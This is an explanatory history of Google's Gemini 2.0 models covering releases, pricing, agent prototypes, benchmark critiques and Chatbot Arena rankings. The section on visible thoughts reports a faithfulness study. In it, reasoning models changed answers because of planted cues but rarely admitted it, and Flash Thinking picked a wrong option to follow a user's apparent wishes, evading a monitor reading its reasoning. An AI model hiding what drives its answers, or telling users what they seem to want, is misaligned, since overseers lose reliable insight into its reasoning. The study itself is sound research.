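# Gemini 2.0: Google's AI models of December 2024 to February 2025

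## What Google released and what it meant by the "agentic era"

Gemini is a line of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that work with text, images, audio, video and computer code. Google announced it in May 2023 as the successor to its language models LaMDA and PaLM 2, released version 1.0 that December, and followed with Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. It released Gemini 2.0 in stages between December 2024 and February 2025, presenting it as built for an "agentic era" in which AI systems would carry out tasks for people as well as answer their questions. Google has since withdrawn the 2.0 models, and its current models are from the Gemini 4 generation.

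Google sells its models in several sizes. In the 2.0 family, Flash was the fast, cheap model, Flash-Lite was cheaper still, and Pro was the largest. Flash Thinking was a variant of Flash that wrote out intermediate steps before giving its answer.

### The releases, stage by stage

Google often opens a model to the public before supporting it for production use. An experimental release lets people try the model and send feedback. General availability comes later, when Google provides that support and paying customers can build products on the model. A public preview falls between the two.

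| Date | Model | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1206 | Experimental, for developers |
| December 11, 2024 | 2.0 Flash | Experimental, for developers and users of the Gemini app |
| December 19, 2024 | 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental |
| January 21, 2025 | 2.0 Flash Thinking, updated | Experimental |
| January 30, 2025 | 2.0 Flash | Regular model in the Gemini app |
| February 5, 2025 | 2.0 Flash | General availability for developers |
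| February 5, 2025 | 2.0 Pro | Experimental |
| February 5, 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | Public preview |
| February 25, 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | General availability |

Flash therefore has three dates that people call its release. When the experimental version came out in December, Demis Hassabis (2024), in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, promised general availability in January. Google partly kept that promise. On January 30, Patrick Kane (2025), in *Try Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Gemini app*, announced that Google's chatbot now ran on the model, and Android Authority, in *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025), reported that the "experimental" label was gone. Developers had to wait until February 5 for a version they could use in production.

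The identity of Exp-1206 took longer to settle. It appeared a year to the day after the first Gemini models, with a date in its name instead of a version number. Simon Willison, a software developer, tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in code, and *New Gemini model* (Willison, 2024) reported that Exp-1206 gave him his best result so far. On December 17, *Try our newest 2.0 Experimental Advanced model in Gemini Advanced* (Kane, 2024) placed it in the 2.0 family and announced that Google was offering it to subscribers of the paid Gemini app. The post warned that the model had no access to real-time information and did not work with some of the app's features. The Decoder, in *Google introduces experimental Gemini 2.0 model for Gemini Advanced users*, guessed that it was a preview of a larger 2.0 Pro. In February Google named Exp-1206 as an example of its early,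 experimental versions of Gemini 2.0, and introduced 2.0 Pro as a response to developers' feedback on them. The guess was probably close, although Google did not call Exp-1206 an early 2.0 Pro in either post.

2.0 Pro never left the experimental stage. Google (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to the Gemini API, which developers' programs use to send requests to the models. The log lists 2.0 Pro's experimental release on February 5, 2025, the addition of Search as a tool on February 28, and a November notice that the model would shut down, but it has no entry for general availability. Google soon moved on to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an experimental version out by March 25 and a stable one in June.

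### Context windows and prices

These models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and Google bills by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Flash and Flash-Lite each had a window of 1 million tokens, which Kane equated with up to 1,500 pages of uploaded files. 2.0 Pro had a window of 2 million tokens, Google's largest at the time.

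The prices were low even by the standards of small models. Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.0 is now available to everyone*, set them beside those of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheap model of the period:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.075 | $0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 (text and images), $0.70 (audio) | $0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 |

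2.0 Pro was a free preview. Google also simplified pricing for the two cheaper models. Gemini 1.5 Flash had separate prices for short and long requests, which made long inputs expensive, while the new models had one price per type of input (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.0*). *Start building with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2025) put the saving on very long inputs at 33%. At the new rate, filling 2.0 Flash's context window with text cost ten cents.

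For example, Google said Flash-Lite could write a one-line caption for each of about 40,000 photos for less than a dollar. That is plausible but leaves little room, because a dollar bought about 13 million input tokens, or some 330 per photo, and also had to cover the captions.

### What Google meant by "agentic"

In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that agentic models can "think multiple steps ahead, and take action on your behalf, with your supervision". While a chatbot asked about flights might advise the user when to book, an agent in Pichai's sense would open the airline's site, enter the dates, compare the results and stop for approval before paying. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 2.0 with agentic focus, coming to Gemini app* (2024) summarized Google's idea of an agent as a system that uses reasoning, planning and memory to get something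 done for a user.

Pichai did not say how many steps a model must manage or how often it must succeed, so the definition was too loose for anyone to test the claim that Gemini 2.0 was "built for" agents. But outsiders could check which new abilities the model had, who could use them, and how well the agents built on it worked.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu attributed the new agents to several improvements, including better planning, following complex instructions, handling long inputs, faster responses and native tool use. Google's product managers emphasized tool use most. At a press briefing covered by TechTarget, they argued that it made the model "natively agentic", and Shrestha Basu Mallick added that Google had trained Flash to use code to chain several tools together.

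### New abilities, and who could use them

Native tool use means that a model is trained to call other software while it writes an answer. The model issues a request, such as a search query or a short program. The surrounding system runs the request and returns the result, and the model continues its answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash could call Google Search, run code and use functions defined by a developer.

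Part of this was old, since Gemini 1.5 Pro could already write Python code, run it and use the output, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *Gemini 2.0 Flash*. He tried the same feature on the new model with a task it could not complete, fetching the title of a web page from a computing environment with no network access. The model tried one software library, found it missing, switched to another and got a network error. It made a few more attempts before giving up, apparently without detecting that it had no connection. This is a small example of the basic loop of an agent, and of a common weakness, which is reacting to each error without identifying what the errors have in common.

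Google's Multimodal Live API was a bigger change. It kept a two-way connection open, so users could stream sound and video to the model and get speech or text back in real time. They could also interrupt the model mid-sentence, as Google explained in *Here are 3 new ways developers can test out Gemini 2.0* (2024). Willison got it running on his phone on the first day and said that talking to a model about what his camera showed was like science fiction. OpenAI had released a streaming interface a few months earlier, but it handled only audio and was expensive.

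Image and speech output were much further from public release. Google announced that Flash could produce images mixed with text, edit an image over several turns of conversation, and speak in a controllable voice in several languages. In December, only early-access partners could use these features, while everyone else got text output. The Flash version made generally available in February also produced only text. Google opened image generation to developers as an experiment on March 12, 2025, and released a live model with billing as a public preview on April 9. Its log has no entry for a generally available 2.0 model with image or speech output, so these two headline features of the December launch never left preview.

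### Astra, Mariner and Jules

Google showed three prototypes of what agents built on the model might do. None was open to the general public in December 2024.

Project Astra was a prototype of a universal assistant that talks with users about what their phone's camera shows. Google had first shown it earlier in 2024. The version built on Gemini 2.0 could switch between languages within a conversation and use Google Search, Maps and the image-recognition service Lens. It could remember up to ten minutes of the current session and some earlier conversations. Hassabis said it responded about as quickly as people do in conversation. A group that Google called trusted testers used it on Android phones, and a few of them were about to try it on prototype glasses. Others could join a waiting list.

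Project Mariner was a web agent that ran as a Chrome extension. It took in the image on the screen and the underlying page elements, such as text, forms and buttons, and typed, scrolled and clicked to complete a task. To keep the user in charge, Google let Mariner act only in the active browser tab and required it to ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as a purchase. Mariner, too, was available only to trusted testers.

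Jules was a coding agent that worked inside GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share their code. A developer could assign it an issue, which is a reported bug or a request for a change. Jules would draw up a plan, edit files and prepare a pull request, a proposed change for the developer to review. According to *Google Previews Jules AI Agent to Automate Software Engineering Tasks*, Google gave access to a select group of Python and JavaScript developers and planned to open it more widely in early 2025.

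### How much Mariner's 83.5% meant

Mariner was the only one of the three for which Google published a test result. It completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a score Google called the best to date. In the same announcement, Hassabis acknowledged that Mariner was "not always accurate and slow to complete tasks", but predicted that it would improve rapidly.

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) had built the test from 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, GitHub and Google Flights. In one task, the agent must find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. In another, it must find where, near a given zip code, a customer can soonest pick up a certain iPad cover. The agent works on the live site, and judges then use its screenshots and actions to decide whether it completed the task, by whatever route. The researchers' own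 agent, which used a version of GPT-4 with vision, completed 59.1% of the tasks.

WebVoyager excludes every site that requires a login or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that sites use to block bots. This matters for Google's claim because many of the errands a person would want to hand over, such as paying a bill or changing a reservation, require a login. Even when a task is to "book" a hotel, the agent often only has to find a suitable one. The benchmark therefore measures looking things up far more than acting on someone's behalf.

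Later work found that WebVoyager was also easy. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) wrote a deliberately crude agent that only typed a query into Google, clicked on a result and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The researchers then assembled a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, where the same agent solved 22%. They ran six well-known agents on the new test and had people judge the results. The best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The drop comes partly from the harder tasks and partly from the researchers telling the agents not to use Google Search.

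Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, stayed closer to the original. Most of them work at Emergence AI, which has its own web agent, so they have a stake in the results, but their audit is specific. They found that about 15% of the tasks asked for facts that a model could probably recall from training or find with one search, such as the world record for the men's 100 meters. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed, and each company updated or deleted these tasks in its own way. After the researchers rewrote the test to remove such problems, Operator scored 68.6%, with results ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com.

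Google did better in the audit than some of its rivals. Three people judged each of Mariner's attempts and the majority decided, whereas several other companies relied on automatic judges, which disagree with human ones in 20 to 40% of cases. But Google did not disclose how many tasks it removed as "obsolete", where it ran the test, or what it did about CAPTCHAs. Akkil and colleagues list a second Mariner result of 90.5%, for a version with tree search, a method that lets an agent explore several possible sequences of actions.

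Neither group tested Mariner, so there is no corrected figure to replace 83.5%, and Operator's drop cannot simply be subtracted from it. But a plain web search solved half the sampled tasks, and that alone makes the score weak evidence that Mariner could handle errands on the open web.

### Deep Research and an early verdict

One agent, Deep Research, reached paying customers on launch day, but it did not run on Gemini 2.0. This feature of the Gemini app took a question, drew up a research plan for the user to edit or approve, and then spent several minutes searching the web, using what it found to decide what to search for next. It then produced a report with links to its sources. Pichai announced Deep Research alongside the new models, but Dave Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, told subscribers to select "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research" from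 a menu to use it. On March 13, 2025, Google moved the feature to 2.0 Flash Thinking and opened it to people without a subscription, as Citron (2025) announced in *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost*.

The most useful agent in the "agentic era" launch showed what Google could build around an older model. It meets most of Pichai's definition because it plans several steps, acts on the user's behalf and waits for approval.

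Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, reviewed the whole collection in December 2024 and had mixed feelings. He thought Flash imitated much larger and more expensive models remarkably well and would open up new uses, but he would not choose it over Anthropic's Claude Sonnet when both were available to him. Exp-1206 seemed solid to him, but he saw no particular reason to switch to it. He called Deep Research a great idea that needed more time. It had copied benchmark numbers incorrectly for him and stated that 40.4% was higher than 62.1%, and it tended to answer precise questions with a generic report on the broader topic. Others were far more enthusiastic. Mowshowitz quoted Dean Ball, who had gathered information from about 100 websites in minutes and rated the result at about 85% on a question he had already researched himself.

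Mowshowitz had little information about the prototypes. He found Astra fascinating, though some of the testers' uses for it puzzled him, and he could not judge Mariner or Jules because he had no access to them. He approved of the slow rollout because he thought agents call for more caution than chatbots. He was most critical of Google's marketing, which he thought failed to explain what the company was offering.

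### What became of them

Google shut Mariner down without warning on May 4, 2026, after about a year and a half, as APH Networks relayed in *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). A notice on Mariner's page directed users to Gemini Agent, a newer product for complex tasks. Android Authority reported in *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) that Google was building many of Mariner's features into the Gemini API and other products. Since October 2025, developers had already been able to use a Google model built to operate a computer.

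Google later expanded Jules with a command-line version and a preview of a public API, which ETCentric covered in *Google Polishes Jules with New CLI and Preview of Public API*. Google had set no product date for Astra in December 2024, but it planned to bring Astra's abilities to the Gemini app and to devices such as glasses. The Live API already gave developers something close to Astra.

Google retired the models in two waves. In November 2025 it announced that it would shut down Flash Thinking on December 2 and the experimental versions of Flash and Pro on December 9. It shut down Flash and Flash-Lite, the two models that had reached general availability, on June 1, 2026, and pointed developers to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google, 2026).

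That date was a postponement from March 31, the date developers had first heard. In *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a user of Google's support forum asked whether the later date was a mistake. In another thread, *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, users asked Google either to keep the 2.0 models running for longer or to commit to an equally cheap successor. They used the models to read scanned documents, extract data and summarize text, not to run agents, and they did not want to pay for reasoning that their work did not need.

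## Flash, Flash Thinking and Pro on fixed benchmarks

The design of the 2.0 models partly explains how Google could sell them so cheaply. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the 2.0 series as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole network, so a bigger network needs more computation for each token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. The network learns how to divide the work during training, so an expert need not correspond to a subject such as law or chemistry. According to *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), this design lets a model's total capacity grow without a matching rise in the cost of serving each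 token.

Google trained the 2.0 models on its own chips, called TPUs, using web documents, code, images, audio and video. It says the main training data ends in June 2024, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists an August 2024 cutoff for 2.0 Pro.

Google did not disclose the models' parameter counts, the usual measure of a model's size (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). When Google says that a small model has overtaken last year's large one, "small" therefore refers to the model's name and price. The model card also omits the number of experts, the quantity of training data and the amount of computation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Flash's improvement over the 1.5 models came from better training and how much from a bigger network.

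### How Flash Thinking worked

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's earlier models started their answers immediately, so they could do little computation beforehand. Flash Thinking wrote a series of thoughts first. Each token of thought added another pass, and the model could build on what it had already written. This let it split a problem into parts, check a result or drop an approach that had failed.

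Google trained Flash Thinking with reinforcement learning to use extra computation to reach more accurate answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Google has said little about the problems and rewards it used, but it described Flash Thinking as the first, experimental version of a method it developed further for Gemini 2.5.

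Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, tried Flash Thinking on launch day. It used 2,277 tokens on a harder variant of the puzzle about ferrying a goat, a lettuce and a wolf across a river. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured for ordinary Flash, about 169 tokens per second, that would take about 13 seconds. He also gave it a drawing of a circle with a radius of 3 and a right triangle with its corner at the circle's center, and asked for the area of their overlap. The model correctly answered 9π/4, a quarter of the circle's area. When he asked for a drawing of a pelican, the model put some of its commentary at the start of the image file, and Willison had to fix the file by hand before it would display.

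At launch, Flash Thinking could take in 32,000 tokens and write about 8,000. It accepted images but produced only text. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the January version raised the input limit to 1 million tokens and let developers have the model run Python code. The January version also scored much higher on tests of math and science.

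Flash Thinking's most visible difference from o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, was that Google let users read its thoughts, while OpenAI hid o1's. *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model* (Albergotti, 2024) called the thoughts an audit trail that could help people understand models and perhaps make them safer. It also called this new, but Alibaba's QwQ already displayed its reasoning. An audit trail is only useful if it records what actually happened, and researchers soon tested whether such thoughts did.

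### What the visible thoughts left out

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. The reasoning models were Flash Thinking, which was paired with 2.0 Flash, QwQ, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. They tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. Because nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly, they introduced a known influence on the answer.

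The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a cue pointing to a different option from its first answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to the cued option, they assumed the cue was the cause and had another AI model judge whether the model had acknowledged this in its reasoning. Repeating the professor's opinion did not count unless the model also indicated that the opinion had changed its answer.

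The researchers used seven types of cue. Flash Thinking acknowledged the professor's influence in 68% of the cases where it switched, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 13% for the best ordinary model. When the prompt contained a long argument for one option, Flash Thinking acknowledged the influence 47% of the time and the best ordinary model 2%. The figures were 49% and 2% when an earlier example had a wrong label. In a subtler test, a small black square marked the right answer in every example and then a possibly wrong option in the real question. Flash Thinking acknowledged following the square 35% of the time and the best ordinary model 3%. In one such case, Flash Thinking worked out that A was correct but chose the marked option, explaining that the user seemed to want it to follow the pattern.

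The models almost never admitted being influenced by two of the cues. When the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, and asked it to reconsider, Flash Thinking never acknowledged the influence. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models acknowledged the influence at rates near zero. The second result matters most for everyday use, because people question a chatbot's answers far more often than they insert cues such as black squares.

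Reasoning models write two to five times as much reasoning as other models, so Chua and Evans checked whether they simply mention everything. Reasoning models still had a clear advantage after Chua and Evans counted false admissions against the models. Models also change 1 to 5% of their answers for no apparent reason, so a few of the supposed cover-ups were probably chance.

Their explanation for the advantage is more tentative. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the whole response. It may give a smooth justification a higher score than an admission that the cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek mainly rewarded R1 for correct final answers, which puts less pressure on the reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o act as a reward model, and in 63% of comparisons it chose the version of Flash Thinking's response that hid the cue. But GPT-4o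 was a stand-in, and Google has not published enough about Flash Thinking's training to show whether the explanation applies to it.

Flash Thinking's thoughts were much more informative than those of ordinary models, but someone monitoring them would still have missed about a third of the professor's influence and nearly all of the user's. The experiment also covered only artificial quiz questions with a single planted cue.

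### Google's own scores

For the models without thoughts, Google compared each new model with its own older ones. These are some of the scores from the model card:

| Test | What it asks for | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers to hard questions in many subjects | 75.8% | 71.6% | 77.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers to expert-written science questions | 59.1% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
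| LiveCodeBench | Working Python programs | 34.2% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| MATH | Solutions to challenging math problems | 86.5% | 86.8% | 90.9% |
| HiddenMath | Solutions to competition problems kept off the web | 52.0% | 55.3% | 63.5% |
| SimpleQA | Facts recalled without a search | 24.9% | 21.7% | 29.9% |
| MMMU | Answers to college-level questions with images | 65.9% | 68.0% | 71.7% |
| MRCR | Correct use of details in inputs of up to 1 million tokens | 82.6% | 58.0% | 70.5% |

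Flash beat 1.5 Pro on ten of the card's 13 tests, and Google says it was twice as fast. Some of its leads are too small to mean much. On GPQA Diamond, the lead amounts to two of the 198 questions. On LiveCodeBench it is 0.3 points, and *Gemini 2.5* later reported 1.5 Pro's score on that test as 30.5% instead of 34.2%, a difference of 3.7 points for the same model. The math results are more convincing. Models can do well on MATH partly because its problems have circulated online for years, but Flash also gained 11.5 points on HiddenMath, whose problems haven't circulated online.

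Long inputs were a weakness for Flash and Flash-Lite, despite their million-token context windows. On MRCR, Flash scored 12 points below 1.5 Pro and slightly below 1.5 Flash, which scored 71.9%. Flash-Lite scored well below both Flash models.

Google published its scores for 2.0 Pro in February 2025, again alongside those of its own models. InfoQ's *Gemini 2.0 Family Expands with Cost-Efficient Flash-Lite and Pro-Experimental Models* reported that Pro was the best Gemini model yet on most of the tests. Its biggest gain was on SimpleQA, where it scored about 50% higher than Flash, which implies a score of around 45%. 1.5 Pro was still better on long inputs. InfoQ also reported complaints on Reddit that the improvement over Gemini 1.5 was "pretty mediocre", though other users found the new models considerably better in practice than they expected from the scores.

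For Flash Thinking, *Gemini Thinks Faster* put the scores beside those of rival reasoning models. AIME is a competition for strong high-school math students:

| Test | Flash Thinking, December | Flash Thinking, January | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.5% | 73.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.6% | 74.2% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMMU | 70.7% | 75.4% | 78.2% | no score listed |

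According to the article's headline, Flash Thinking outperformed DeepSeek-R1. It did on GPQA but not on AIME. Ordinary Flash, in the version Google released in February, scored 60.1% on GPQA and 71.7% on MMMU. The December version of Flash Thinking scored slightly lower on both, so its long reasoning brought no visible benefit on these tests. The January version scored far higher.

### What the choice of comparisons hid

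A developer chooses which tests to publish and which models to compare against, so it can make a modest model look strong without reporting false numbers. Google's February table for Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. It showed that Pro beat the previous year's Gemini but left out OpenAI's o1, which was well ahead of Pro on science questions.

The tests also fit poorly with Google's "agentic era" slogan. Google says in the model card that Flash is better at function calling, a form of tool use, but all 13 tests in the card's results table require an answer, a program or a translation, and none has the model carry out a task over many steps. On The Agent Company, an outside benchmark that simulates office work at a software firm, Flash scored 19% and 1.5 Pro 8%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025)*. This result probably supports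 the slogan better than anything in Google's own table, although Flash still failed at most of the work.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who had reviewed o1 in September 2024, tried some of the same problems on the December version of Flash Thinking. In *Google's new "thinking" model isn't quite as good as o1* (2025), he found it close to o1 and far better than any ordinary model he had used. It solved brain teasers that models of the time often got wrong, correctly answering that 9.9 is more than 9.11 and that 20 pairs of dice cannot add up to 250. TechCrunch, however, had found that it miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Lee thought the release mattered mainly because of price. OpenAI's cheapest reasoning model cost 40 times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Google had a lot of room to undercut it.

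Lee's verdict looks generous given the December version's AIME score, which was less than half of o1's. But he did say that o1 was better, and his own puzzles measure different things from a math competition.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. Its pages for the individual models, including Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Pro* and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)*, give a less flattering picture than Google's announcements:

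| Test | 2.0 Flash | 2.0 Pro | Flash Thinking, January | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 66% | 57% | 77% | 69% |
| Aider Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 38%* | 36% | 18% | 62% | 57% |
| Fiction.liveBench (questions on long stories) | 61% | 42% | 53% | 83% | 69% |
| LiveBench (a mix of regularly updated tasks) | 61% | 65% | 67% | 76% | 72% |

*December version of Flash; the other Flash scores are for the February version.

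Pro did no better than Flash on Aider Polyglot, although Google introduced it as its strongest model for coding. Flash Thinking scored half as high on that benchmark as the model it was built from. Of the five models, Pro had the lowest score on long stories, despite having the largest context window.

Google reported a GPQA score of 74.2% for the January version of Flash Thinking, but Epoch AI lists 57%. Epoch does not seem to grade more harshly in general, since its scores for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are within three points of the published ones and its score for ordinary Flash is higher than Google's. Google and Epoch may have run the model differently, for instance with different limits on how long it could reason. The 57% may be too low, because in Epoch's tests on a mock version of AIME, a math exam, Flash Thinking scored 58%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 53% and far ahead of ordinary Flash at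 31%.

### The models on one scale

To compare models across many tests, Epoch AI combines the results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so success on a hard test counts for more. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models mean anything. Because the group recalculates everything as new results arrive, a model's score can shift by a point or two even if nobody has tested it again. The following scores all come from the data that Epoch AI used in an analysis of September 2026:

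| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 126.9 | 121.0–128.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 132.7 | 128.5–133.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 135.6 | 132.1–137.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 135.8 | 132.7–137.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 131.1–139.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
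| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |

The scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking and Pro were too close together to rank. Pro, Google's largest model, was not measurably better than Flash, its cheap one. Flash Thinking was clearly behind o1, although its score may be too low if its 57% on GPQA is a mistake.

Flash comes out best. In December 2024 it had the highest score of any non-reasoning model, and its February update kept that position until OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at the end of the month. Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well within the uncertainty, but its lead over GPT-4o mini, which is more expensive than Flash, exceeds it.

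The index also has the same weaknesses as the tests it is built from. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and they report some of the scores themselves. Epoch AI limits the problem of self-reported scores by including results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, regardless of the outcome.

By December 2026 the record on the index had reached 173. In the same version of the data, 2.0 Pro had 135 and ranked 147th of 248 models, after ranking 4th of 93 at its release. Even o1, at 141, was 32 points below the record. The best models now score 97% on GPQA Diamond and 88% on Aider Polyglot. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that relationship had held, the 38 points between 2.0 Pro and the record would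 mean more than seven doublings, though such a long extrapolation is unreliable.

A record score does not mean that a model can do a job reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff.

The scores of Google's small models have risen along with the record. In the September data, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, which replaced the 2.0 models, scored 154.4 and 145.2. Flash-Lite, Google's budget model from March 2026, scored higher than o1.

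## How users ranked the models in blind votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website also called LMArena, asks visitors which of two answers they prefer, whereas fixed benchmarks have right answers. Google's experimental models repeatedly took first place there between November 2024 and January 2025.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for one, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one seems better. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It also filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name, so a voter's opinion of Google or OpenAI should have little influence (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

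Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena therefore looks for the set of scores that best explains all the votes together. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Rearranged, the formula gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points for a win rate of p. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reports that Gemini-Exp-1114, a Google preview from November 2024, had win rates of 62% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% against OpenAI's o1-preview and 50% against GPT-4o. Ignoring ties, these correspond to leads of about 85, 42 and 0 points. A model's score depends on its results against all opponents, so the formula may be slightly off for any one pair.

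The formula comes from chess, where the Elo system updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight because players improve. An AI model normally stays the same after its release. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the organizers therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry method, which fits all the votes at once and ignores their order. The method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The switch made the scores more stable and their confidence intervals more accurate.

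Those intervals determine the ranking. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. A model ranks first if the votes have not shown any other model to be better, so several models can share first place. A new model with few votes can rank higher than it would with more votes, because its wide interval is more likely to overlap with those of better models.

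### Who led, from November to February

| Date | Model | Overall place |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1114 | First, shared with GPT-4o |
| November 20 | New version of OpenAI's GPT-4o | First |
| November 21 | Gemini-Exp-1121 | First |
| December 6 | Gemini-Exp-1206 | First |
| By December 19 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Third |
| December 19 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First |
| January 21, 2025 | Flash Thinking, updated | First |
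| February 18 | Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI | First |

First place changed hands three times in November, so quickly that *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121* (Willison, 2024) covered all three changes in one short post. It was unclear at the time whether Exp-1114 was a version of Gemini 2.0. Google later counted Exp-1206 as one, so that model's first place is the earliest that definitely belongs to the family.

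Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reported that Exp-1206 also led in math, creative writing and hard prompts, and tied with OpenAI's o1 in coding. The o1 version in that tie was probably an early or small one, because the full model was still missing from the ranking two weeks later.

Its absence also made Flash Thinking's debut look better. On December 19 the Arena announced that Flash Thinking was first in every category, in a post quoted in Neowin's *Google takes on OpenAI o1 series* (2024). The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1* noted that the full o1 was not included and predicted that it would do better. By mid-February, however, o1 had a score of 1353, according to Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI*, while the updated Flash Thinking had 1385. By the formula,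 Flash Thinking would win about 55% of votes against o1, although o1 had outscored it on science, coding and questions about long stories.

Ordinary Flash did well for a cheap model. It placed third overall, second in math and creative writing, and first on hard prompts. 2.0 Pro joined the ranking in February, but Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* (2025) listed it behind Flash Thinking. Google's largest model did not stand out from its small ones in the votes or on the benchmarks.

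Grok 3 then took the lead with 1,402 points from 7,829 votes, the first score above 1,400. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*, noted that it led every category. Its 17-point lead over Flash Thinking corresponds to winning about 52% of votes between the two. Google returned to first place in March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose lead of about 40 points was the largest jump the ranking had seen, according to Sharma (2025) in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*. A 40-point lead still corresponds to winning only about 56% of votes.

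### Length and formatting

People tend to prefer longer answers with headings and lists, even when the content is no better. The Arena publishes a second ranking, called style control, that tries to remove this effect. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. For each vote, they record how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The calculation then scores these features as well as the models. If voters usually pick the longer answer, the calculation attributes more of those wins to length and less to the model.

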